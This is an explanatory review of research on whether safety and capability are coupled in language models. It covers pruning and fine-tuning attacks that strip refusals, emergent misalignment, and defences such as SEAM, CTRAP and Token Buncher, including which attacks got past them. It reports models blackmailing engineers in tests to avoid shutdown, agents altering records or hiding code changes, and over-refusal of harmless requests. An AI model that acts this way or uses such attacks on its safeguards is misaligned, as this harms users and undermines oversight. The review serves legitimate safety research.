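Any claim about how couplings behave over a whole training run is still a hypothesis. In Falconer's mice, the estimated genetic correlation was accurate for four generations and then badly wrong. The equivalent test for a model would be to measure the cosine between safety and capability, predict how fast safety will fall when training holds capability constant, and check the prediction after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. The biological finding that strong correlations change more slowly than weak ones might also apply to models, but its explanation relies on gene frequencies, which a single model doesn't have.

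Timescales don't transfer from breeding to fine-tuning, even though a generation and a training step occupy the same place in the equation. A coupling may survive 1,000 generations only because no mutation that could break it ever arose. A thousand steps of gradient descent are a much more severe test.

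## Are safety and capability already coupled in trained models?

The skills of today's language models could have become coupled to their safety without anyone designing them that way, because the same weights produce both. Researchers have looked for this coupling by deleting weights and by comparing how different kinds of training change them. Their results suggest that refusing a harmful request depends on a model's general skills, but that those skills depend very little on refusing. A model's dispositions are often more tightly coupled to one another. For example, fine-tuning a model to give bad advice about car maintenance can also lead it to suggest robbing a bank.

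### Deleting the weights behind refusals

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried to remove safety from two Llama 2 chat models. They scored each weight twice, once for refusals of harmful requests and once for ordinary answers. The score multiplies the weight by its gradient to estimate how much setting the weight to zero would change the probability of a given answer. They then set to zero the weights that scored high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

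Deleting less than 3% of the weights made the smaller model, with 7 billion weights, comply with nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six tests of language and reasoning stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Guessing would score about 38%, so a fall to 50% would remove about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. But a second method, which removed a few directions from each table of weights instead of single weights, raised compliance to 71% and left accuracy at 58%.

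When Wei and colleagues instead deleted the weights that mattered most for refusals, including those that ordinary answers also needed, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. A model has to understand a request for help with fraud before it can recognise the crime and refuse, and it uses the same understanding for everything else. An attacker can leave the shared weights alone and delete only those specific to refusing. Lake sticklebacks lost their pelvic spines in a similar way, by losing one switch for a gene but keeping the gene itself, which the rest of the body still needed.

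If safety depended only on certain weights, freezing them should protect it. Wei and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca examples. With ten examples, freezing the 67% of weights most important for safety reduced compliance with harmful requests from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, it reduced compliance only from 94% to 89%. They suspect that fine-tuning created new routes around the frozen weights.

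### What safety training does to the weights

In a successor to that work, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that newer models use to write harmful answers. Deleting at most about 0.001% of the weights, or 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, made harmful answers much rarer, even when the researchers used tricks that stopped the model from refusing. Weights they had identified from malware requests alone also mattered for hate speech and instructions for violence.

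The model mostly kept its general skills. The largest drop was in following instructions, and the model also refused harmless requests more often, including some for financial advice. As a control, Orgad and colleagues tried to delete factual knowledge in the same way and could not separate it from other abilities, so the method doesn't isolate every ability equally well.

The separation was much clearer in safety-trained models than in their pretrained versions, and it was stronger in larger models. In successive versions of one open model, OLMo 3, the separation extended beyond refusals only after the stage that taught the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. Current safety training therefore seems to make harmful behaviour *easier* to separate from capability. This helps developers who want to delete the harmful behaviour, but not those who want the model's skills to depend on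 its safety. Even after deletion, fine-tuning on harmful examples largely brought the behaviour back.

Guo and colleagues offer one explanation for why refusals are so easily disturbed. They measured how sensitive a model's answers were to small changes in its weights. On average, the most sensitive direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. After 100 harmless fine-tuning examples, sensitivity in part of the last layer rose about elevenfold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science. A behaviour that depends on so few directions can fail while most of the model's knowledge stays intact.

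### The case for entanglement

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion from five small Llama and Qwen models. They compared each model's weights before and after safety training and extracted the main directions of change. If these directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should depend on them more than harmless fine-tuning.

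When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of a fine-tuning update that lay along the safety directions, they preserved more of its effect than when they used random directions. This was true whether the model was learning mathematics or harmful answers, so any training seems to have a large effect along these directions. Surprisingly, in models with ordinary alignment training, the weight changes from learning harmful answers were more similar to those from learning mathematics than to those from undoing the alignment.

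They also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then tried to filter out the harm by removing the part of the update along the safety directions. This reduced harmfulness, but it reduced the gain in mathematics at about the same rate. This is a serious problem for defences that rely on such a filter.

But this kind of entanglement doesn't protect a model from an attacker, who needs only one change to the weights that makes the model both more capable and less safe. Ordinary fine-tuning on the mixture, before any filtering, made such a change. It raised the mathematics score of the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 74% to 81%, and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5.

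The deletion experiments and the comparison of directions are therefore compatible. Two behaviours can share most of their mechanism, and have correlated gradients in the tangent kernel, while a small part of one remains separate. With a genetic correlation of 0.8, the breeder could still make her mice lighter without shortening their legs. Similarly, an attacker could use a few weights that matter only for refusals to remove refusals without reducing capability.

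### The cost of making a model safe

Safety training can reduce capability, a loss researchers call the safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers it as a separate topic in the alignment of models that write out their reasoning before answering.

A safety tax couples safety to capability, but in the wrong direction for a developer who wants to deter attackers. If adding safety lowers capability, an attacker who removes the safety may also regain some capability. The developer needs capability to fall when safety is removed.

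Some of the tax may also come from how models are scored. A model that refuses a harmless question gets no marks for it, even if it could have answered correctly, and this is partly why the over-cautious models in Orgad and colleagues' experiment scored lower on instruction-following. Some of the tax also seems avoidable, given Sun and colleagues' success in adjusting the safety gradient.

### Emergent misalignment

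In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for this broad misalignment caused by training on narrow bad data.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with wrong answers about health, law, cars and other subjects. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for wrong answers without showing it any. They took this as a sign that the model already represented the broad misalignment and that it was easy to bring out.

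In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI looked for features that control misalignment by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Of 2.1 million features, OpenAI picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, and tested each by strengthening it. Strengthening the feature with the most control over misalignment made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In ordinary text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains.

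On this account, the model learned in pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, or personas. A character who gives dangerous medical advice in a story is likely to behave badly in other ways too. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the whole persona, including its other bad behaviour.

Pretraining data seem to affect how far misalignment spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used tasks that each had an aligned and a misaligned version. When pretraining included more of the misaligned versions, misalignment learned on a hard task spread further. Its strength on other tasks rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 of its strength on the original task. For an easy task, the pretraining mixture made little difference.

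### Is there really one bad character?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the persona account is too simple. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely each of 822 test questions resembled the planned training data in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, questions less like the training data tended to draw less malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from the training data and malice. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so the relationship for single questions is probably weaker. Models that were only instructed to be evil, without fine-tuning, showed no consistent relationship.

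Giving the same content as computer code instead of advice also roughly halved the misalignment. The internal direction associated with misalignment sometimes differed between fine-tuned models. In one model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy fine-tuned on insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

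Orgad and colleagues found more sharing. They deleted a small set of weights before fine-tuning, which reduced broad misalignment but still let the model learn the narrow bad behaviour. Deleting weights identified from one subject usually worked for another. But all three subjects (medicine, finance and extreme sports) came as requests for advice, where Li and colleagues also found similar directions. Bad dispositions are therefore coupled, but the coupling seems strongest among situations that resemble the fine-tuning data.

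How easily the damage can be repaired is also disputed. OpenAI returned the measured misalignment of a model fine-tuned on insecure code to zero with only 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that similarly rapid repairs depended largely on the lengths of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

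### Learning only the narrow behaviour

We can test whether two dispositions are coupled as we would test leg length and weight, by trying to change one while holding the other fixed. In the forum post *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but behave well otherwise. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 bad answers, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

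Adding good advice on other subjects did not confine the bad advice to medicine. When one-sixth of the examples were bad, the model still became broadly misaligned. When the bad examples were diluted enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Penalizing any change in the model's answers outside medicine worked. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

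So the coupling can be broken, but when Turner, Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty and kept training on the medical data, the narrowly misaligned model became broadly misaligned again. The broad solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one with a smaller change to the weights, and random disturbances harmed it less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule and found no good run that fitted the training data as well with less broad misalignment.

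It seems odd that a model should learn bad medical advice better by becoming bad in general. One hypothesis, raised in the discussion of the post, is that a narrowly misaligned model has to recognise which questions are medical, and mistakes add heavily to its training penalty. Suppose a broadly misaligned model always gives the bad training answer a probability of 0.9. A narrow one does the same on 19 medical questions out of 20, but fails to recognise the last as medical and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.01. The penalty for each question is the negative logarithm of this probability, so the one mistake triples the average penalty, from about 0.11 for the broad model to 0.33 for the narrow one.

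The fine-tuning method might matter too. LoRA trains a small addition to the model called an adapter, whose rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each table of weights. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suggested that an adapter of limited rank has too little capacity to learn a new skill such as writing insecure code, so it strengthens an existing bad persona instead. If so, misalignment should peak at intermediate ranks, because an adapter of very low rank would learn almost nothing and one of high rank could learn the skill itself.

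Cundy, at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs each, and found that misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50. But only about 2% of answers were misaligned, most of the effect came from two questions, and some misalignment remained at the highest ranks. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a rank-1 adapter is enough to cause misalignment when trained on other data. Limited rank may contribute to the coupling, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

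### Creating and removing a coupling

In an experiment described on an internet forum, a researcher deliberately coupled two unrelated dispositions. The researcher first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on risky financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned, and froze the resulting adapter. The researcher then trained the weights underneath it, using answers that expressed a love of owls when the adapter was attached and the model's normal answers when it was detached. Finally, the researcher discarded the adapter, leaving a model meant to behave normally until someone fine-tuned it on similar bad advice.

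The coupling persisted with a new adapter. After fresh fine-tuning on the same financial data, the model named the owl as its favourite animal in 91.7% of answers. After fine-tuning on two other kinds of bad advice, neither of which was used to create the coupling, it did so in 64.2% and 74.2%. The preference for owls had apparently become linked to something that all three kinds of misalignment share.

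The researcher then used a similar method to weaken emergent misalignment itself. This time the weights underneath learned to reproduce the original model's answers to ordinary questions, whether or not a misaligned adapter was attached. This took five rounds, each with a fresh adapter trained on bad medical advice. Afterwards, new fine-tuning on bad advice had less effect outside its own subject:

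| Subject of the bad advice | Broad misalignment before | Broad misalignment after | Bad advice on the subject before | Bad advice on the subject after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 26% | 11% | 56% | 46% |
| Finance | 51% | 26% | 90% | 92% |
| Extreme sports | 22% | 9% | 90% | 91% |

In finance and sports, the model learned the narrow bad behaviour just as well, but broad misalignment fell by about half or more. A developer can therefore change the side effects of later fine-tuning in advance. This was a small proof of concept, though, and nobody tried to defeat the coupling. An attacker who wanted to remove the model's preference for owls could add some examples in which it prefers dogs.

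### Does good behaviour spread as well?

If bad dispositions are coupled, good ones might be too, and training a model to behave well in one situation could improve its behaviour in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, Claude's developer, in *Teaching Claude Why*. In earlier tests, some models facing fictional dilemmas had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models to advise users on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour in such tests to about zero, even though advising someone is very different from facing the dilemma oneself.

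Training directly on situations like those in the tests improved the models' scores on those tests but not in separate audits of their behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked better because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AI, also reduced misbehaviour by more than two thirds.

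Models can still misbehave in situations that developers didn't train them on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people in the tests after training on artificial dilemmas of this kind. But Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training data. After blackmail had become less common, Anthropic also found new kinds of failure in simulated workplaces, including agents altering records or hiding a change to a program.

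A developer therefore can't assume that a model with one good disposition will have the others. Whether good dispositions occur together depends on the training data, as it does for bad dispositions.

### Why a coupled disposition is not a coupled skill

Even a strong coupling between dispositions might not deter someone who wants to remove a model's safety, because a model's dispositions can change while its capabilities remain. A disposition determines which of many possible answers a model tends to give, while a capability determines whether it can produce a good answer at all. For example, a model that has started to praise owls can still write about dogs, and one that has become malicious can still program.

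The models in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work. Coherence is a weak test of capability, and the models could still have lost skills it doesn't measure. But the improvement suggests that misalignment doesn't necessarily make a model incoherent, and that earlier misaligned models gave confused answers because of how researchers trained them.

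Broad misalignment could still be a nuisance to an attacker, since someone who wants accurate instructions for making a poison has little use for a model that also lies to its user. But removing refusals doesn't have to bring out a malicious persona. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request by leaving refusals out of its training data. It gave misaligned answers in 7% of their tests, in a few narrow areas such as suicide, but showed no general malice. The ten examples that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to be absolutely obedient were meant to produce a similar model. An attacker wants a model like these, helpful and willing to do anything. Its bad dispositions wouldn't hinder the attacker much unless they were coupled to its *skills*.

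## How are models trained so that removing safety damages capability?

To deter an attacker, a developer has to tie a model's refusals to its skills, which ordinary safety training doesn't do. Since 2022, several research teams have tried to build this coupling into models before release. A strong attack on a model trained with the most developed method makes it write gibberish instead of harmful answers. But some attacks bypassed the coupling in its developers' own tests, and a rival team found that the coupling can make the model much less capable for honest users.

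### Blocking a single task

The term "self-destructing model" comes from Henderson and colleagues, who wanted to publish models that people could use for good purposes but could not easily retrain for a known harmful one. Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), simulates this retraining. In each round, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps and measures how well the copy performs. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well, while also training them on a task the developer wants to keep. The algorithm also tunes the simulated attack's learning rate throughout training to make the attack stronger.

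The test of MLAC used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and short professional biographies. The model was supposed to recognise a person's profession but not their gender. With the original pronouns, even a model with random weights could learn to recognise gender from ten examples, so every pronoun was replaced with "they" or "their". Rehearsing 16 steps of an attack was enough to keep the attacker's accuracy close to that of a model with random weights, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps and the attacker could try 50 combinations of settings. Without any rehearsed steps, the defence had no visible effect.

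MLAC makes one task hard to learn but doesn't couple that task to anything else, so the model doesn't self-destruct, despite the name. An attacker who fails to teach it about gender still has a model that recognises professions. Henderson and colleagues also left open whether honest users could fine-tune such a model for new purposes.

### Making two gradients oppose each other

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduced a method called SEAM that does create a coupling. It uses two sets of examples: harmful requests with compliant answers, and ordinary requests with good answers. The loss on each set measures how improbable the model finds those answers, so training on a set lowers its loss. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient of the harmful loss and *g*ₒ the gradient of the ordinary loss. A small step of harmful fine-tuning with learning rate η changes the ordinary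 loss by about:

−η(gₕ · gₒ)

The attacker's fine-tuning also improves the model at ordinary tasks if the two gradients point in similar directions, but it raises the ordinary loss if they point in opposite directions. SEAM therefore trains the model to make the cosine of the angle between the gradients as low as possible.

This cosine, which training deliberately makes negative, corresponds to a negative genetic correlation between capability and compliance with harmful requests, so safety and capability become positively correlated. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the cosine is −0.8. A step that lowers the harmful loss by 0.01 then raises the ordinary loss by 0.008. Adding ordinary examples with a weight of 0.8 would cancel this side effect. As with the breeder's mice, this would slow the attack, here to 36% of its former speed, but it would stop the attack only if the cosine were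 exactly −1.

The full training objective has three terms:

L = L(unlearn) + αL(refuse) + β cos(gₕ, gₒ)

The unlearning term makes harmful answers less probable, so an attacker has to take more fine-tuning steps to elicit them, and each step reduces capability. Too much unlearning would ruin the model, so SEAM uses the logarithm of the harmful loss, which weakens the term's effect as the loss grows. The refusal term trains the model on refusals that GPT-4o wrote for the same harmful requests. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.01.

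Lowering the cosine term takes a lot of computation because it requires calculating how each gradient would change if the weights changed, which involves second derivatives. A model with 7 billion weights has about 49 billion billion of these. SEAM avoids computing them because it only needs the change in each gradient along one direction. It calculates the gradient, shifts the weights slightly in that direction, calculates the gradient again and divides the difference by the size of the shift. For the harmful gradient, the direction is the part of the ordinary gradient at right angles to it, and vice versa. A shift of 0.001 worked well. Much smaller or larger shifts gave poor estimates, which either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the coupling. Even with this shortcut, the cosine term roughly tripled the training time.

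### From refusals to gibberish

Wang and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2-7b with SEAM for 500 steps, using 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 from Alpaca. The model's average score on four multiple-choice tests fell slightly, from 51.6 to 50.8. They then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 new harmful examples for 250 steps, at five learning rates. The table gives averages over 20 runs. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score for the model's answers, from 0 to 100.

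| Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness, unprotected | Capability, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | Capability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

In the examples Wang and colleagues printed, the protected model still wrote fluent refusals when fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.00005. At 0.0001, it produced long strings of commas and short words such as "to" and "the", and its capability was near chance. Its harmfulness was close to zero at that rate because it could no longer write a sentence.

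The coupling also covered kinds of harm that the developers had left out of training. In one test, Wang and colleagues used SEAM to train a model on seven of the 14 categories in their harmful data, then attacked it with the other seven. After the strongest attack, the unprotected model scored 77.5 for harmfulness and 48.9 for capability, while the protected model scored 0.0 for harmfulness and 26.6 for capability.

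The weakest attack in that test did better, leaving the protected model with a harmfulness of 11.7 and a capability of 49.7. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its capability stays above 30, so this attack narrowly succeeded. One attack also compromised a protected Llama model with 3 billion weights, which ended with a harmfulness of 17.5 and a capability of 40.4. The unprotected version reached a harmfulness of 77.4, so SEAM still prevented most of the harm.

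### What causes the collapse

Wang and colleagues left out one term at a time to find out which part of SEAM was responsible. Without the cosine term, capability hardly fell under any of the attacks. Without the unlearning term, it fell, but less than with full SEAM. Without the refusal term, the model was close to guessing.

They also varied β, the weight of the cosine term. With β at 0.0001, a hundredth of its usual value, an attack at a learning rate of 0.0001 produced a model that scored 67.5 on harmfulness and 47.3 on capability, which is what an attacker wants. With β at 0.001, the same attack produced a model that scored zero on harmfulness and 25.1 on capability. This is good evidence that the coupling causes the collapse.

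The strength of the coupling is less clear. Wang and colleagues plotted the harmful and ordinary gradients in two dimensions and found them more than 90 degrees apart. Any negative correlation would produce an angle above 90 degrees, but a cosine of −1 requires 180. The angle in a two-dimensional plot can also differ greatly from the angle between the full gradients, which have billions of dimensions.

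The most revealing attack mixed harmful examples into ordinary ones. When 20% of the data was harmful, the unprotected model reached a harmfulness of 76.6, while the protected one reached 9.5. The protected model's capability was 50.8, almost the same as before the attack, so it stayed safe without its capability collapsing. The ordinary examples probably repaired the damage to capability as fast as the harmful ones caused it, much as selecting for leg length keeps a breeder's mice from getting shorter legs. That may have left progress towards harmfulness too slow to matter in a short run. The unlearning and refusal terms could also explain the result, since this experiment didn't test them separately. Either way, the model kept its capability, so the attacker could spend more time training it.

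Wang and colleagues also tried a purely harmful attack with an added penalty for getting worse at ordinary tasks. At the highest penalty weight they tried, 0.2, harmfulness was 9.4 and capability 44.6, only slightly better for the attacker than without the penalty. But 0.2 is low, since with the cosine of −0.8 in the earlier example, the attacker would need a weight of 0.8 to cancel the loss of capability.

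Several other attacks failed, including freezing the middle layers, adding noise to the gradients and training with the cosine term reversed. Training slowly for 50,000 steps also ended in collapse. Wang and colleagues could not repair a collapsed model either. Fifty passes through 10,000 examples raised its capability score from 24.5 to 25.8 at best. Lande's equation predicts that the mice eventually recover their leg length, but it describes small steps, and this model had moved far from where it started. An attacker who has kept the original weights can go back to them and try a gentler attack.

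The coupling didn't stop an attack that finds a direction in the model's internal activity that leads to refusals, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer use it. The attack worked on 99% of harmful requests with the unprotected model and 98% with SEAM. It doesn't follow the gradient of any harmful data, so it isn't hindered when that gradient opposes the ordinary one. Further training on 500 more varied refusals cut the success rate to 36%, but that is a separate defence and doesn't strengthen the coupling.

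### Rehearsing one harmful step

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) began by fine-tuning models on harmful examples after applying other methods meant to erase harmful knowledge. The erasure slowed learning at first, but after about 400 steps the models had learned the harmful data about as well as an unprotected model. Yi and colleagues concluded that attackers rely on a model's general ability to learn, so a defence should make harmful fine-tuning destroy that ability.

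Their method, called CTRAP, minimises:

L(align; w) + λL(collapse; w − αgₕ)

The first term trains the current weights, *w*, to give safe and helpful answers. The second applies the collapse loss to the weights after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, w − αgₕ. This loss is low when the model predicts the same token, "error", at every point in an ordinary conversation. It is 13.8 if the model gives "error" a probability of one in a million, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. Training with CTRAP therefore favors weights with which the model answers normally now but would repeat "error" after a harmful step.

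A little algebra shows how close this is to SEAM. If *g*꜀ is the gradient of the collapse loss, then for a small step:

L(collapse; w − αgₕ) ≈ L(collapse; w) − α(gₕ · g꜀)

The first term on the right has to stay high, because a model that already repeats "error" can't answer anyone. Training can therefore lower the total only by making the harmful gradient and the collapse gradient point in the same direction. SEAM makes harmful learning work against ordinary skill, while CTRAP makes it push the model toward a particular kind of breakdown.

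Yi and colleagues tested CTRAP on three models. After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers was 11% with CTRAP and 66% without it in Gemma2-9B, 2% and 37% in Qwen2-7B, and 31% and 53% in Llama2-7B. In Llama2-7B, the share with CTRAP was only 3% after 300 examples, so the protection weakened as the attack grew. A trap that keeps damaging the model should protect it more as the attack grows.

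The evidence that capability collapses is also weaker than it is for SEAM. In the printed examples, answers begin with a few normal words and then repeat "error", but the main tests measure harmfulness, not remaining capability. Yi and colleagues also report that the collapse loss rises during an attack, although by their formula it should fall as "error" becomes more likely.

The size of the simulated step, α, matters a lot. In one test with 100 harmful examples, 2.2% of answers were harmful when α was 0.1, compared with 12.2% when α was 0.01 and 10.5% when α was 1. A developer has to choose α before knowing how anyone will attack the model.

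### Unrelated answers and random words

*SDD* is much simpler. It uses ordinary supervised training on 8,000 harmful requests, each paired with a good answer to something unrelated. Asked how to bully a child, the model might describe J.K. Rowling's career. The reasoning is that harmful fine-tuning makes a model's original answers less probable, so if those answers are well-written general text, the fine-tuning should damage the model's ability to write such text. A variant puts a one-sentence refusal before the unrelated answer.

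With this protection, the chat version of Llama-2-7b scored 47% on MMLU. The score fell to 29% after harmful fine-tuning but rose to 49% after benign fine-tuning. These results are consistent with coupling but don't establish it, because the comparison lacks an unprotected model after the same harmful fine-tuning, and a crude attack can do a lot of damage even without the protection. In *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning an unprotected Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples cut its score on school maths problems from 89% to 33%.

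Feng and colleagues then attacked the same model with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's own harmful answers. Its maths score stayed at 89%, and it gave harmful answers to 79% of one set of dangerous requests. SEAM lowered that rate only to 72%, and CTRAP to 69%. Both methods build their coupling from the gradient of written harmful answers, and this attack doesn't use written answers.

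Token Buncher defends against attacks that use reinforcement learning, which can only reward differences between a model's answers. It trains the model to respond to harmful requests with almost no variation, so the attacker has little to reward. A second part of the training, the Token Noiser, deals with whatever variation remains. At each point in a refusal, the model learns to give the expected token 99% of the probability and to scatter the other 1% at random over the rest of the vocabulary. An attack that moves probability away from the refusal then moves much of it to random tokens, which turns the answer into nonsense.

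After the same attack, harmful answers fell to 0.3%, and accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge was 8% instead of 65%. Attacks using role-play and invented scenarios raised harmful answers to 14%, until Feng and colleagues added some examples of this kind to the defence. The Token Noiser mainly couples refusal to coherent answers on *harmful* topics. Broader skills declined when the attacker first used supervised fine-tuning to get past the refusals.

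### What each method ties together

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, divide such defences into those that try to stop a model from learning harm and those that let it learn but make its capability collapse. MLAC belongs to the first kind, and SEAM, CTRAP and SDD to the second. The methods also differ in how far ahead they look and in the data they need:

| Method | What an attack is meant to damage | Harmful steps simulated | Data the developer used |
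|---|---|---|---|
| MLAC | Only the blocked task | Up to 16 | Labelled biographies for both tasks |
| SEAM | Performance on ordinary requests | None, only the gradients at the current weights | 4,000 harmful requests with answers and refusals, 4,000 ordinary examples |
| CTRAP | Prediction of any text | 1 | 5,000 harmful examples, 5,000 safety examples, 5,000 ordinary conversations |
| SDD | Quality of general answers | None | 8,000 harmful requests with unrelated answers |
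| Token Buncher | Coherence on harmful topics | None | 10,000 harmful requests, 800 ordinary ones |

None of these objectives requires the coupling to last for the hundreds or thousands of steps that a real attack may take. SEAM's coupling lasted for 250 steps or more in its developers' tests, but Zloczower and colleagues later found that CTRAP and SDD weakened under longer attacks. Each method's developers chose the harmful data and the skills to protect, but an attacker may care about other skills. The choice of ordinary data seems to matter little for SEAM, which worked about as well when Wang and colleagues replaced Alpaca with maths problems.

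### The cost to honest users

Customers could also accidentally trigger a coupling that destroys capability. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless fine-tuning sharply raised compliance with harmful requests, sometimes after as few as 100 examples. An honest customer's training can evidently move a model in a harmful direction, and in a protected model, the same movement might damage the skills the customer was paying for.

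In their developers' tests, SEAM and CTRAP did little damage to performance on benign tasks. After benign fine-tuning on four tasks, the Llama model with SEAM did about as well as the unprotected one. The largest loss was in maths, where it scored 17.3% instead of 18.8%. In separate tests on medicine, law and maths, the two models' scores differed by at most 1.4 points. Models with CTRAP also had average scores across three tasks within a point of the unprotected models', though Qwen2-7B lost three points in maths.

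Most of these tests were easy, because sorting news stories is very different from answering a harmful request. A harder case would be a poison-control centre that fine-tunes a model on questions about overdoses. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they fine-tuned on 2,000 requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. The protected model's capability rose slightly, from 50.8 to 52.4, and it refused fewer safe requests than before.

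But they used LoRA, which changes the model less than full fine-tuning does. In their other experiments, even harmful fine-tuning with LoRA left the protected model's capability between 44 and 49, far from collapse. The test is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if an honest user retrained all the weights on sensitive material.

Protection can also make a model less useful before anyone fine-tunes it. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, SEAM lowered the average capability of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights from 61.5 to 55.2. Feng and colleagues measured much larger losses. In Qwen2.5-7B, SEAM cut the score on school maths problems from 89% to 36%, and CTRAP cut it to 60%. The model answered 60% of safe requests with SEAM and 80% with CTRAP, down from 98% without either. Ministral-8B answered 97% of safe requests before SEAM and 18% after. With Token Buncher, the Qwen model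 still scored 88% in maths and answered 96% of safe requests.

Feng and colleagues ran rival methods at default settings when comparing them with their own. Wang and colleagues searched for a suitable learning rate for each model and reported that SEAM lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average capability by only 2.6 points, but they used multiple-choice tests, which may miss damage to skills such as working through a maths problem in writing. Careful tuning might avoid much of the loss, but a developer who checked only multiple-choice scores could publish a badly damaged model without noticing.

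## Does coupling protect safety during ordinary fine-tuning?

Most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to remove its refusals, but refusals hardly ever come up in their training data. Biologists' models of traits that go unused for many generations suggest that such a trait lasts longer if it shares genes with a trait in constant use. In a language model, sharing may instead cause refusals to be lost sooner, because fine-tuning changes the parts of the model that the new task uses.

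### How unused traits disappear

A trait can disappear because selection acts against it or because selection no longer maintains it. Cave fish, for example, could have gone blind because eyes waste energy in the dark, or because mutations that damaged the eyes no longer did any harm.

Richard Lenski's long-running experiment on *E. coli* shows how hard it is to tell whether adaptation or random mutation caused a loss. Twelve populations have lived on glucose alone for more than 50,000 generations. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, recounts that after 20,000 generations many populations seemed to have lost the same abilities to use other foods. Random damage should differ between populations, so biologists concluded that adapting to glucose had caused the losses. Nicholas Leiby and Christopher Marx later measured growth directly and found fewer such trade-offs. The heaviest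 losses were in populations that had evolved high mutation rates, which suggests random damage that selection didn't remove. Such damage builds up slowly at the normal mutation rate, because a population picks up only about one harmless mutation every 1,000 generations.

Antibiotic resistance also declined in these bacteria, which grew without antibiotics. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports ten times as many cases of lower resistance as of higher, and either process could explain the decline. Selection against an unused trait is clearer in yeast kept in constant conditions. In *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks*, three mutations helped the cells in those conditions but reduced their fitness when they starved.

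Ordinary fine-tuning has almost no equivalent of random damage, because when nobody scores a trait such as safety, gradient descent changes it only as a correlated response to learning the task.

### Sharing with a trait in use

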